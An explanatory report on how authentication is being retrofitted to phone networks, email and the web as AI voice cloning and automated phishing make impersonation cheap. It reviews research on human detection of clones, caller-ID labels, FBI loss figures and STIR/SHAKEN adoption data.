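# How quickly authentication can be added to phones, email and the web once AI makes impersonation cheap

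## What it means to add authentication to an open network

Authentication means checking that a message or call comes from its stated source. Telephone calls, email and the web all came into general use without a reliable way to do this. Engineers have tried several times over the past thirty years to retrofit one, with mixed results. The problem has become more pressing because AI can now imitate a particular person's voice, face or writing style for very little money.

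The designers of the telephone network and the internet had reasons for leaving out authentication. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014) explains that the old telephone network had a small number of carriers that trusted one another to pass on accurate caller information. A carrier that cheated was easy to find and punish. Internet calling ended that arrangement, because a small company, possibly abroad, can now act as a carrier in one call and a customer in the next. Getting onto the early internet required an account on one of very few connected computers, and the security engineer Hallam-Baker recalls in *Security Protocol Failures* (2007) that a student who misbehaved risked a visit to the dean's office. There were also no banks or shops online to steal from. The network later grew to a billion users, and universities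 could no longer discipline the people using it.

### Who fills in the sender's name

When someone makes a phone call, the equipment at their end first sends a set-up message that includes the calling number. Peterson's *Secure Telephone Identity Threat Model* (2014) describes how a caller can forge that number. An office switchboard puts a number of the caller's choosing in the message, the phone company copies it into its own set-up message, and the receiving phone displays it. Anyone with an internet phone can do the same. Peterson assumes that nobody can stop this, and that a defence can at most help the receiving end tell authorised numbers from unauthorised ones. Scammers often use a local number, or that of a company or agency the victim already trusts, according to *Caller ID Spoofing* (2023), a consumer guide from the US telecoms regulator, the FCC. A forged number can also give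 access to voicemail, because some systems play a person's messages to any call that shows that person's number.

An email carries two sender addresses, and the sending computer supplies both. It first gives the receiving server a return address for error reports, like the one on an envelope. Then it sends the message, with the "From" line that the reader sees at the top. Klensin (2008), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, the standard for passing mail between servers, tells receiving systems not to infer anything about one address from the other, and acknowledges that "fairly casual users" can make a message seem to come from somewhere else. In CERN's *Computer Security* (2016), an article from the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, the writer sends mail as Mickey Mouse. The standard's latest revision, *SMTP* (2025), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes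 most internet standards, keeps most of the early features unchanged, and some of the wording is over forty years old.

Authentication on the web is half finished. Since the mid-1990s, browsers have been able to check which site they have reached, but sites have no equivalent way to check which program is visiting them. The program reports its own name in a field called User-Agent. The IETF's web standard discourages programs from using each other's names, but treats the practice as a harmless request for pages designed for the other program.

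Programs that visit websites can give a false name, and Googlebot, the program that reads web pages for Google's search engine, makes a good disguise because few sites want to turn it away. Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake* reports that Duane Forrester, who had just launched a small site, counted 799 requests in Googlebot's name over two weeks, of which 107 came from Google's network addresses. Only six of 33 visits in the name of AI assistants were genuine, and some of the fakes were looking for files where sites keep passwords. Forrester could identify the fakes because an address is harder to fake than a name, since a program must give an address where it can receive the page it requests. Google publishes its crawlers' addresses so that site owners can compare.

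One new site is a poor guide to the web at large, because scanners probably visit every site and so will make up most of the traffic to a site with few real visitors. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, studied two weeks of traffic claiming to come from 16 AI crawlers and scrapers and found that 5.7% of it was fake. DataDome, another vendor, reported in early 2026 that PerplexityBot had the highest rate of faked requests in its data, at nearly 2.4%. Most requests carry a true name, but a site can't identify the fake ones from the name alone.

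### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature gives the recipient a way to test a message. It depends on two long numbers, called keys, that a computer generates as a pair. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, software runs it and the private key through a calculation that produces a short string of characters, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then run a second calculation, which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, so changing even one letter makes it fail. An attacker can still record a signed message and resend it unaltered, which Peterson counts among the things a caller-ID forger can do. Designers therefore usually have the sender sign the time and the intended recipient along with the message.

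The test does not show whose key it is, so certificates are used to link keys to names. A trusted third party, the certificate authority, uses its own private key to sign a statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. Browsers come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept. They trust every authority on the list equally, which is a weakness. *Network protocols and their use* (2019), from APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, says the system is only as good as its poorest authority. A domain's owner can instead publish the public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of names, as is done for email signatures.

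The mathematics behind authentication has been available for decades, and most of the difficulty lies in getting people to adopt it. By 2007 the IETF had issued four specifications for end-to-end email security. Hallam-Baker found none of them in wide use, although Outlook and other common mail programs had supported one of them for almost ten years.

### Four questions inside "who is this?"

Signatures can reliably show which identifier (a phone number, an email domain or the name of a program) something came from, but not whether to trust it. DMARC, the standard for checking the domain in an email's "From" line, is an example. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, explain that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use in that message, and is no sign that the message or the owner deserves trust. A fraudster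 who registers a domain can pass every time.

Knowing which person or organisation is behind an identifier depends on whoever issues it. Peterson and colleagues point out that if phone numbers are cheap and the companies that assign them do not verify who is requesting them, robocallers can keep switching from one identity to another. Email has the same gap. The IETF's *DMARCbis* (2024), a draft of the current standard, does not cover lookalike domains or misleading display names, so a message with the display name "Your Bank" can pass the check even though it comes from a domain one letter away from the bank's own.

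Spoofing is forging an identifier, while impersonation is pretending to be someone else by any means. Either can happen without the other. A telemarketer who puts random numbers in the caller ID field to avoid being traced is spoofing, but is not pretending to be anyone in particular. A caller who poses as a bank clerk from an honestly registered phone is impersonating without spoofing, and no check on the number will catch it.

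A signature on a phone number or domain does not show whether the sender is human. A site can identify Googlebot with some confidence, for example, but Googlebot is a program. Researchers have proposed a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, which does not reveal who that person is.

Recipients need to know whether a sender is allowed to use an identifier, because many people use someone else's with permission. Doctors who ring patients from a mobile phone want the surgery's number to appear, and call centres show the number of the company they work for. Klensin calls most efforts to stop users putting other people's addresses in the "From" line misguided, because people legitimately send mail on one another's behalf. Permission is harder to check for an AI agent, an AI system that acts on networks for a person or organisation, for example by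 browsing, calling, writing or paying. The agent's maker may be able to prove which program it is, but a shop also needs to know whether the customer told the agent to spend $300. That requires a delegation, a checkable statement that a named person or organisation has allowed the agent to do specified things.

### Signing, checking and enforcement

In a retrofit, some parties publish records or attach signatures, and others verify them on arrival. Receivers can then enforce the checks by blocking, rejecting or warning about whatever fails. Signing, checking and enforcement arrive separately, and a receiver can check for years, logging failures, without enforcing anything. Under DMARC, the owner of a domain can ask receivers to reject mail that fails, but receivers are free to ignore the request because some genuine messages fail too (Herr and Levine).

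Experience supports this caution. DNSSEC adds signatures to the DNS, and the computer that looks up a name withholds any answer that fails the signature check. When a large US network operator first switched on these checks, nasa.gov had a fault in its keys, and the operator's customers couldn't reach the site at a time of great public interest in NASA. According to APNIC, the operator could turn the checks off again or keep a list of exceptions by hand.

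Enforcement also depends on nearly everyone signing. A signature identifies good traffic, but a missing one proves little while many honest senders still don't sign. APNIC makes this point about internet routing, where operators could not treat everything unsigned as bad until adoption was universal. Forrester had the same problem on a small scale in the Search Engine Journal article. Sixteen requests in the name of CCBot, another crawler, came from addresses with no name on record, so the script could not classify them as fake, and Forrester had to trace the owners by hand.

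While authentication is only partly deployed, receivers must keep accepting unauthenticated traffic. This is fallback, and an attacker who forces it is carrying out a downgrade. Peterson suggests that in some cases a receiver could use a caller's history. A voicemail system could remember which callers have had authenticated numbers before, and require a further check, such as a PIN, when the authentication is missing. This does not help someone who answers a call from a stranger, because there is no such history to check.

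"How long did it take?" therefore has several answers for any one system. Five dates keep them apart.

| Date | When it arrives |
|---|---|
| Standard published | A full public specification first appears, from which any operator can build |
| Half of senders signing | Half of the parties who could publish records or attach signatures do so |
| Half of receivers checking | Half of the parties who could verify them do so, whether or not they act on the result |
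| Failures blocked | The main receivers block, reject or visibly warn about failures as normal practice |
| Plateau reached | The share that sign or check stops rising by more than a point or two a year, at whatever level |

This report counts DMARC's publication from January 2012, when the group of companies behind it made the specification public and any operator could start using it. DMARC entered the RFC series, where the IETF's standards appear, in 2015 as an informational document, and joined the standards track only in May 2026, according to Azad's *DMARCbis Is Published*, a post on a vendor's site. SIDN, the registry for Dutch domain names, says in *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security* that organisations already using DMARC would notice very little change in 2026.

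The date when half of a phone network has adopted authentication depends on whether one counts calls or carriers. Suppose ten large carriers handle 90% of calls and a thousand small ones handle the rest. If only the ten sign, the network has passed the halfway point by calls, since 90% leave with a signature, but not by carriers, since only about 1% are signing.

Some of the dates may never come, because adoption can level off well below half. In 2019, after twenty years of work on DNSSEC, APNIC found that few domain owners signed their domains, and it saw little hope in the rate at which others were starting to.

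### What AI changes, and what it leaves alone

AI has made little difference to the sender field, because forging a phone number was cheap well before cloning a voice was. An FCC page archived in May 2009 warned consumers about caller ID spoofing while Congress was still considering whether to make it a crime, and Peterson and colleagues wrote in 2014 about "new and inexpensive tools" for forging numbers.

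AI changes what happens after the recipient picks up the phone or opens the message. Frauds that relied on conversation used to need a person for every call, and someone who could pass for the victim's daughter was hard to find. Recorded robocalls reached huge numbers of people but could not answer questions. Software that speaks in a copied voice and responds to what it hears largely removes this trade-off, so one operator can run many conversations at once, each tailored to its target. In email, AI removes the clumsy wording that used to give many frauds away.

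Peterson analyzes only the number that appears while a call is being set up, and notes that authenticating it implies nothing about who then speaks. A call can also be transferred to someone else after it connects. Suppose a father gets a call in his daughter's voice. If the caller has forged her number, signing numbers, checking the signatures and enforcing the results would expose the call, provided all three are in place along its route. If the call instead comes from an unfamiliar number with a valid signature, and the caller claims to have lost her phone, the check correctly passes, and the father has only the voice and the story to judge by.

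## Experiments on whether people can spot AI impersonation or use verification labels

In experiments, people do little better than chance at telling a cloned voice from a real one. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 US residents with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using only two recordings of each person, and then ran two listening tests.

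In one test, 304 people listened to pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one was a clone of the speaker's voice, the median listener still answered "same" 83% of the time. Listeners could usually tell apart two different people with similar voices, answering "same" for only 11% of those pairs.

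In the other test, a separate group of 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones, so guessing would score 50%. Listeners recognised the clones 61% of the time and the real voices 67%, and about a fifth of them did no better than guessing on the clones. The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did somewhat better with longer ones.

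Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners performed even closer to chance. Fifty people in the UK heard 80 spoken sentences, half from real speakers and half from clones of the same speakers. They judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human, so they were right 52% of the time. Another fifty heard the same real recordings mixed with generic AI voices, which the software had matched to a speaker's gender and accent without copying anyone's voice. They judged only 41% of the generic voices to be human.

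In that second group, listeners called 81% of the real recordings human, up from 62%, although the recordings were the same. People seem to judge a voice against the others they have just heard, and convincing fakes make them doubt real voices. A third experiment, also with fifty listeners, mixed all three kinds of voice, and listeners again called the clones human almost as often as the real speakers (70% against 72%).

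The two teams' results may differ because of how they prepared the clips. Lavan's team gave the software about four minutes of speech per person. They also removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned clips, which may have taken away cues that listeners use. Earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues cite found accuracy of 70% to 80% with clones from less advanced tools. Lavan's team collected its data in October 2024, so today's clones are probably harder to detect than those in either study.

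Training has not helped much so far. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not make them better at telling it from real speech. The paper suggests that more specialised training, which is untested, might teach people to use the differences their brains already register.

### Faces and video

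Barrington and colleagues review studies in which people did no better than chance at telling AI-generated head shots from photographs. Some studies of videos of people talking found accuracy only slightly above chance. A large study of fabricated political speeches found accuracy of 80% or more, but viewers already know how famous politicians look and talk.

These tests used still images or recorded clips, so viewers couldn't test the person shown by, for example, asking them to turn their head. Evidence about live calls comes mostly from complaints. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips did not quite match the voice, or a cough could be heard but not seen. People reported these cases because they noticed something wrong, so the complaints are of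 little use for estimating how often a live fake goes unnoticed.

### Phishing emails that AI wrote

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link or hand over information. Researchers usually test how people behave by sending them such messages and counting who clicks. Random guessing provides no baseline for this measure, so they compare the result with the click rate for ordinary spam.

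In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They split them at random into four groups. One group got a reworked piece of spam, and 12% clicked. Another got an email that human experts had written to suit students and researchers in general, and 54% clicked. The third group got emails from a tool that searched the web for each person, wrote a profile, and drafted and sent a message based on it, all without human help. Again, 54% clicked. In the fourth group, a person could correct the tool's work before it sent anything, and 56% clicked.

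Each group had about 25 people, and roughly three clicked on the spam, compared with fourteen on the AI emails. That difference is large, but the groups were too small to show whether the software was slightly better or worse than the experts. The true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The measured rates may also be too low, because only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, and some of the others may never have opened the message.

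*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found click rates of 30% to 44% for emails written by GPT, against 69% to 79% for emails written by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message credible and relevant. By late 2024, AI-written emails had caught up with those written by experts.

When participants explained their decisions, about 40% of the answers in the two AI groups cited the email's personal details as a reason to trust it, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the spam group. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, because the emails had to come from a custom domain. Email authentication does not catch misleading domains, so readers have to notice them.

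### What an imitation costs

Heiding and colleagues researched and wrote phishing emails to four targets by hand, which took about 34 minutes per target. At a wage of $15 an hour, each manual email costs about 200 times as much as one from the tool, which costs roughly four cents. They estimate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when there are enough targets to repay the cost of building the tool.

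Cloning a voice is also cheap. Barrington and colleagues describe the robocall that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. A magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, whose voice cloning started at $5 a month.

AI can also help defenders. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, rate how suspicious 381 emails were. It caught 97% of the 363 phishing messages and wrongly flagged none of the 18 genuine ones. But 18 genuine emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged one genuine email in ten would be unusable in an office, yet it would still have about a 15% chance of making no mistakes on 18. Phone calls are even harder to screen because, according to Barrington and colleagues, most detection methods do not work during a call.

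### Do labels help?

If people can't judge the content, they could use a label to see whether the identifier passed a check. The best-known example is the padlock that browsers used to display beside a web address to indicate that the connection was encrypted and the certificate matched the site's name. In 2006 Rachna Dhamija, Doug Tygar and Marti Hearst showed 22 people 20 websites and asked which were fraudulent. Nearly a quarter of the participants never looked at the address bar or the security indicators.

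In 2023, Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral settings icon. The company's 2021 research had found that only 11% of participants understood what the padlock meant. Many people took it to mean that the site itself was trustworthy. By then, nearly all phishing sites also had a padlock, because fraudsters can get certificates for domains they control.

Labels on phone calls have similar problems. US carriers sign caller ID under the STIR/SHAKEN framework, and phones can show the result to the person being called. *Characterizing User Comprehension in the STIR/SHAKEN Anti-Robocall Standard* (2021) surveyed 806 people on how carriers should treat calls with each result, and interviewed 20 about sample displays. The standard defines each result precisely, but people had trouble understanding the results, and misreading the displays led them to plan responses the designers had not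 intended.

*I used to live in Florida* (Munyaka, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) tested behaviour more directly. The researchers used an app to imitate incoming calls on 27 people's phones over two weeks, using six different call displays. Some calls appeared to come from the participant's contacts, and others from businesses or unknown callers.

| Display on the incoming call | Calls received | Share answered |
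|---|---|---|
| "Verified Caller ID", with a tick | 129 | 40% |
| Blue background, no wording | 106 | 28% |
| No label | 132 | 24% |
| "Unverified Caller" | 112 | 22% |
| "Potential Spam" | 122 | 13% |
| "Spam" | 137 | 9% |

The "verified" label had the most effect on calls from numbers people did not know. Answered calls from unknown numbers made up 18% of all calls with the label and 8% of all calls without one. But the difference between the "verified" display and the plain blue one was not statistically significant, so part of the effect may come from the blue colour being reassuring. The study also had only 27 participants, too few to say much about the public.

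An earlier study, *Are You Going to Answer That?* (2020), had similar results. According to Munyaka and colleagues, it found that warnings based on users' own designs were no better than other warnings at keeping people from answering spam calls, but made people more willing to answer authenticated calls from unfamiliar numbers.

That helps a hospital whose patients ignore its calls. It also helps a fraudster with an honestly registered number, if the person answering takes the label as a sign that the caller can be trusted. Labels therefore work best when criminals cannot easily get a verified identity.

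Munyaka and colleagues also interviewed 17 people about how they interpreted these displays. Some relied so heavily on the caller's name that they would answer a call marked as spam if it seemed to come from a saved contact. They thought caller ID and spam detection were separate systems, and did not realise that a spam warning on a friend's number might mean that someone had forged it. In a survey of 143 people, adding a name to a spam call made people more likely to say they would answer. Blind people may miss the warnings altogether, since nine of the ten visually impaired interviewees had never heard their phone read one aloud.

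### What a laboratory can't reproduce

Half the voices in a typical experiment are fake, but in ordinary life nearly all callers are who they seem to be, so a larger share of a listener's accusations would be wrong. Suppose one call in a thousand uses a cloned voice, and a listener performs as people did in Barrington's second test. Out of 100,000 calls, the listener would catch 61 of the 100 clones but also accuse more than 32,000 real callers. Fewer than one accusation in 500 would be right. Most people would stop being suspicious, and would then miss more than the 39% of clones that listeners missed in the laboratory.

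Time pressure also matters. Barrington's listeners had to hear each clip to the end before answering, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer. A parent who hears a crying child ask for bail money has to decide while the caller is still talking. Munyaka and colleagues acknowledge that their app could not give people realistic consequences for answering.

Victims may also be expecting the message. Heiding and colleagues came closest to capturing this, because their emails arrived in real inboxes on ordinary working days. One participant trusted the email because it offered work in their field while they were looking for a job. A fake call from a bank will also work better on someone who has just reported a lost card. Experiments that send everyone the same stimulus average the results across people who are and aren't expecting it, while a fraudster who sends thousands of messages needs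 only a few to arrive at the right time.

Victims may have an advantage over the listeners in these voice experiments, who were judging strangers' voices. A father who has known his daughter's voice for years may notice a wrong word or an odd rhythm that a stranger would miss. But he would be listening over a phone line, which carries less detail than the recordings in the studies.

### Reported losses

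The newest official US figures come from the FBI's report released in April 2026. People filed just over one million complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, this was the first time in the report's 25 years that it included a section on AI. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

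| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
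| All types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Most of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, where criminals use AI to run thousands of conversations at once and to make videos of celebrities endorsing fake schemes. Scams that clone the voice of a relative in trouble get the most attention, but they accounted for a little over $5 million.

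These figures are surely too low, partly because many victims never report. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes a man who lost $800,000 of retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. It puts reported scam losses at $15.9 billion and cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried to correct for this by estimating that Americans lost $148 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion involving AI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, and the group appears to have multiplied everything by the same factor. If so, its AI figure adds no new information about AI.

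Identifying which frauds used AI is the harder problem. A complaint gets the AI tag if it refers to AI, which depends on what the victim noticed and chose to write down. Listeners in Barrington's first test took a clone for the real speaker about four times in five, so many victims of a cloned voice will not know that the voice was fake. A victim who does learn that the caller was a fraud still can't tell whether the voice came from software or a good mimic. Some investment frauds may have used no AI, so the gap between AI-related and total investment losses can't by itself show how many victims fail to realise that AI was involved, though the FBI argues that it does.

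The tag can also overcount, because a fake investment scheme that promises profits from an "AI trading robot" refers to AI even if a person wrote every message. The bureau's tables of losses among people over 60 show no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier official count to measure growth in these losses against.

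## Telephone calls: caller ID authentication measured since 2021

Statistics on caller ID authentication go back further than statistics on AI fraud. TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software to carriers, has published monthly figures on signed calls in the United States since April 2021, two months before large carriers had to start signing. According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8% of the calls its customers received from other carriers that month were signed. That was the highest share it had recorded, more than five years after the first deadline.

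The signing system, STIR/SHAKEN, has two parts. The IETF wrote STIR, the protocols for signing a calling number. The US telecoms standards body ATIS and the SIP Forum, an industry association, wrote SHAKEN. It specifies how carriers apply those protocols so that one company's signatures work on another's equipment.

### One call from end to end

When a dental surgery rings a patient, the surgery's carrier writes a short token containing the calling number, the number dialled, the time and a grade. Before passing the call on, the carrier signs the token with its private key and puts it in the call's set-up message, along with the web address of the matching certificate. Anyone along the route can read the token, although FCC documents describe it as encrypted.

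The set-up message may pass through several intermediate carriers before it reaches the patient's carrier. That carrier fetches the certificate, confirms that an approved authority issued it, and checks the signature with the certificate's public key. It also compares the number in the token with the number the phone will display. If every check passes, it knows which carrier vouched for the number and how strongly. It can then pass the result to software that blocks or labels suspicious calls, or show a tick on the patient's phone.

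The grade is called the attestation. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of rules proposed that May, sets out what each grade requires. A carrier can give an A only if it put the call onto the network itself, can identify the customer, and has established that the customer is entitled to the number. The surgery would get an A if its carrier had also issued its number. If the surgery had rented the number from another company, its carrier would know the customer but not whether the customer had a right to the number, and would normally give a B. A carrier gives a C when it passes on a call from someone it can't vouch for, such as a call from abroad.

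The standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a right to use a number, and some have given calls an A rating on the customer's word alone, as the carrier that signed the 2024 New Hampshire robocall did. Resale makes that right harder to check. Many businesses buy their phone service from a reseller, which buys capacity from a wholesaler. The wholesaler often puts the call onto the network and signs it, but it may know only the reseller and not the business making the call.

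### Who may sign

Only vetted carriers can get a certificate for signing calls. An industry board, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the conditions. A contractor, iconectiv, checks each applicant and issues a token to those that pass. The carrier presents this token, which is separate from the one attached to each call, to an approved certification authority, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire, so carriers must keep presenting their tokens to continue signing. The FCC counted 11 approved authorities in April 2026, down from 15 at the start of 2025.

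Carriers pay for the system themselves, and fees for 2026 range from $450 for the smallest to $97,500 for the largest. According to the STI-GA's report on 2025, iconectiv revoked the tokens of 99 carriers that had not paid and another 99 that had not filed the data used to set their fees. Sixty of these were later reinstated. Only seven carriers lost their tokens after the FCC removed them from its register, and the report mentions none that lost one for signing calls improperly.

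The vetting also depends on government records. When the federal government shut down in the autumn of 2025, the FCC databases that iconectiv uses went offline or stopped updating, and new carriers had to wait for the government to reopen.

### Why one old link is enough to lose the signature

The token travels in SIP, a message format that only internet-based phone networks use. Parts of the US network still run on older switches, whose signalling system can carry the calling number but has no standard place for the token. When a call crosses onto an older link, the equipment at the border copies the number across and drops the token. If the call later returns to an internet-based network, it still has the number but not the token.

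One such link anywhere on the route is enough to remove a call's signature. If a call passes over three links between carriers, and each has an 80% chance of using internet protocol (IP), the call has only a 51% chance of arriving with its signature (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even if every carrier signs every call. The patient's carrier can't tell a call that lost its signature from one that never had one, so it has to accept both.

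Some intermediate carriers must sign calls that arrive unsigned. Because they did not originate the calls, they can give only a C, and the signature identifies them, not the surgery's carrier. Domestic intermediate carriers have this duty only for calls that come straight from the originating carrier over an IP link, so it does not help a call that lost its signature on an older link.

### The timetable

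Congress required call signing in the TRACED Act of December 2019. The FCC then set deadlines by type of carrier. Its *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), a proposal in the same proceeding, lists most of them.

| Date | What happened or fell due |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The IETF and ATIS have published the standards, and the industry sets up the STI-GA |
| December 2019 | Congress passes the TRACED Act |
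| 30 June 2021 | Carriers with more than 100,000 lines must sign and check calls on their IP networks |
| 30 June 2022 | Small carriers that rely on other companies' networks must do the same |
| 30 June 2023 | Small carriers with their own networks must do the same, and gateway carriers must sign unsigned foreign calls that show US numbers |
| 31 December 2023 | The first intermediate carrier on a route must sign calls that the originating carrier left unsigned |
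| 18 September 2025 | Carriers with a duty to sign must use their own certificates |

The FCC gave large carriers 15 months' notice, gateway carriers 13 months and intermediate carriers about ten, and says they generally met the deadlines. Small carriers got longer because signing calls cost them more relative to revenue and few vendors served them. The FCC later moved the deadline up a year for small carriers without their own networks because it considered them a likely source of illegal robocalls.

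Before September 2025, many small carriers paid another company to sign their calls with that company's certificate, so the signature identified the wrong business. Under rules the FCC adopted in November 2024, a vendor can still do the technical work, but the carrier must choose the attestation and use its own certificate. Carriers had to comply fully by 18 September 2025. According to the STI-GA, more than 550 carriers joined the system in 2025, most of them between June and September, compared with a little over 100 in 2024.

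Carriers have never had a deadline for authenticating calls on non-IP networks. The TRACED Act delays the duty until a suitable method exists and is reasonably available. Under FCC rules from 2020, a carrier can comply by converting to IP or by showing that it is taking part in industry work on a solution. In April 2025 the FCC proposed to replace this arrangement with a deadline. Carriers would have two years after the new rules took effect to convert to IP or adopt a method of authenticating calls on older equipment.

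The FCC has not followed this with a final rule. In May 2026 it was still asking whether to require such a method or only to forbid carriers from choosing non-IP routes when an IP route is available. Even if it adopted a rule in December 2026, carriers would have until about the start of 2029 to comply, more than seven years after the first signing deadline.

The FCC is also considering a move to all-IP connections between carriers, and sought comment on it in October 2025. The move would remove the problem altogether. Rural carriers support it but object to bearing a disproportionate share of the cost while larger carriers benefit, Law360 reports in *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs*.

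### What the FCC proposed in 2026

The FCC's May 2026 proposals would change signing, checking and enforcement together. Carriers could give a call an A-level attestation only if they had issued the number themselves or if the customer had a certificate from the company that issued it. Resellers that deal directly with callers would have to choose the attestation, since they know who the caller is. Intermediate carriers would have to sign calls that reach them over older links.

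The proposals would also require carriers to block unsigned calls that arrive over a direct IP link and show a North American number, except emergency and other public safety calls. This would be the first general rule in the United States against accepting unsigned calls. The FCC itself notes that a dishonest carrier could avoid the rule by dropping its IP connections and sending all its calls over older ones.

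Much of the rest concerns the companies that let bad calls in. ZipDX, a conferencing company that analyses robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had studied. The FCC wants every carrier to collect and verify ownership records, addresses and other details from the carriers that send it calls, and to cut off any carrier likely to be a source of illegal calls. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (July 2026) proposes tighter entry requirements for the register in which carriers must appear before others may accept their calls.

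Two small exemptions remain. One covers carriers that cannot get a signing token. FCC staff found 338 carriers claiming it and thought none had properly explained why it applied. The other covers small satellite phone companies, and only nine have claimed it. The FCC's draft of *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) proposed repealing both. The satellite industry objected, and the version the FCC adopted a week later proposes ending the first and only asks for comment on the second.

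### How many calls arrive signed

Figures TransNexus gave the FCC show that the share of calls arriving with a signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. The company's measure then rose to 54.8% in August 2026.

While the share of calls that were signed fell, the number of carriers signing them rose. TransNexus' customers received signed calls from 997 other carriers in November 2024 (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2024*, 2024) and from 1,472 in October 2025 (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025*, 2025). The September 2025 rule probably explains part of the increase, because a carrier that switches from a vendor's certificate to its own adds a name to the count without adding any signed calls. TransNexus attributes the falling share to more calls passing over non-IP links, in some cases because carriers chose those routes to remove the calls' signatures.

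Better compliance after September 2025 may have contributed to the recovery, but the sample also seems to have changed. The data came from "well over a hundred" carriers in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* and from "hundreds" in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026). If the company had taken on many customers with better IP connections, the share would have gone up without any carrier changing what it did.

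The series also covers only carriers that bought TransNexus' software, which probably raises the share because these carriers have up-to-date equipment. It leaves out calls between two customers of the same carrier, which lowers the share because those calls never cross an older link to another company. TransNexus also sells a way to get signatures past non-IP links, so it has a commercial interest in blaming those links. But in its *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, a summary of submissions to the FCC, eight of the 13 filers also named non-IP links as a problem.

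The figures also do not distinguish calls that lost a signature from calls that never had one. The FCC's 2025 proposal cites the series for an estimate that as many as 57.2% of calls that may have been signed arrive unsigned. But that number is what remains after subtracting the 42.8% that arrived signed, so it includes every call that nobody signed. In August 2026 the company reported that 33.8% of calls had A-level attestation, 5.7% had B and 8.0% had C. These add up to 47.5%, and the company does not explain the missing seven points.

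Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells call analysis to carriers, publishes a second series. It divides calls by carrier size, and the gap between large and small carriers is very wide. TNS counts AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Lumen, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon as the seven largest carriers, and gives these shares for 2025 (TNS 2026).

| Type of call | Seven largest carriers | Smaller carriers |
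|---|---|---|
| All calls | 79% | 17.5% |
| Mobile and landline | 85% | 21% |
| Internet phone services | 35% | 13% |

TNS's headline compares 85% for the large carriers with 17.5% for the small ones, but only the second figure includes internet phone services. The figures are 79% and 17.5% with those services included for both groups, or 85% and 21% with them excluded. Internet phone services did worst in both groups even though their calls start on IP equipment, so starting there is not enough to get a signature to the other end.

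TNS describes its figures as traffic between carriers of the same group, so they would leave out calls from a small carrier to a large one. Those calls matter a great deal to a rural business whose customers use Verizon. Trade groups for smaller carriers told the FCC that the largest companies can pass signatures to one another, while small ones cannot offer their customers the same protection because they lack IP connections to the rest of the network.

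The signed share of traffic between large carriers may have stopped growing. TNS (2024) reported that it was 85% in 2023, and it was also 85% in 2025. This comparison assumes that TNS measured both years in the same way.

Adoption is much lower when measured by carriers rather than calls. The STI-GA had authorised more than 1,900 carriers to sign calls by the end of 2025, fewer than one for every five of the 10,872 filings in the FCC's register in April 2026. However, many of the companies on the register are resellers or foreign carriers with no duty to sign.

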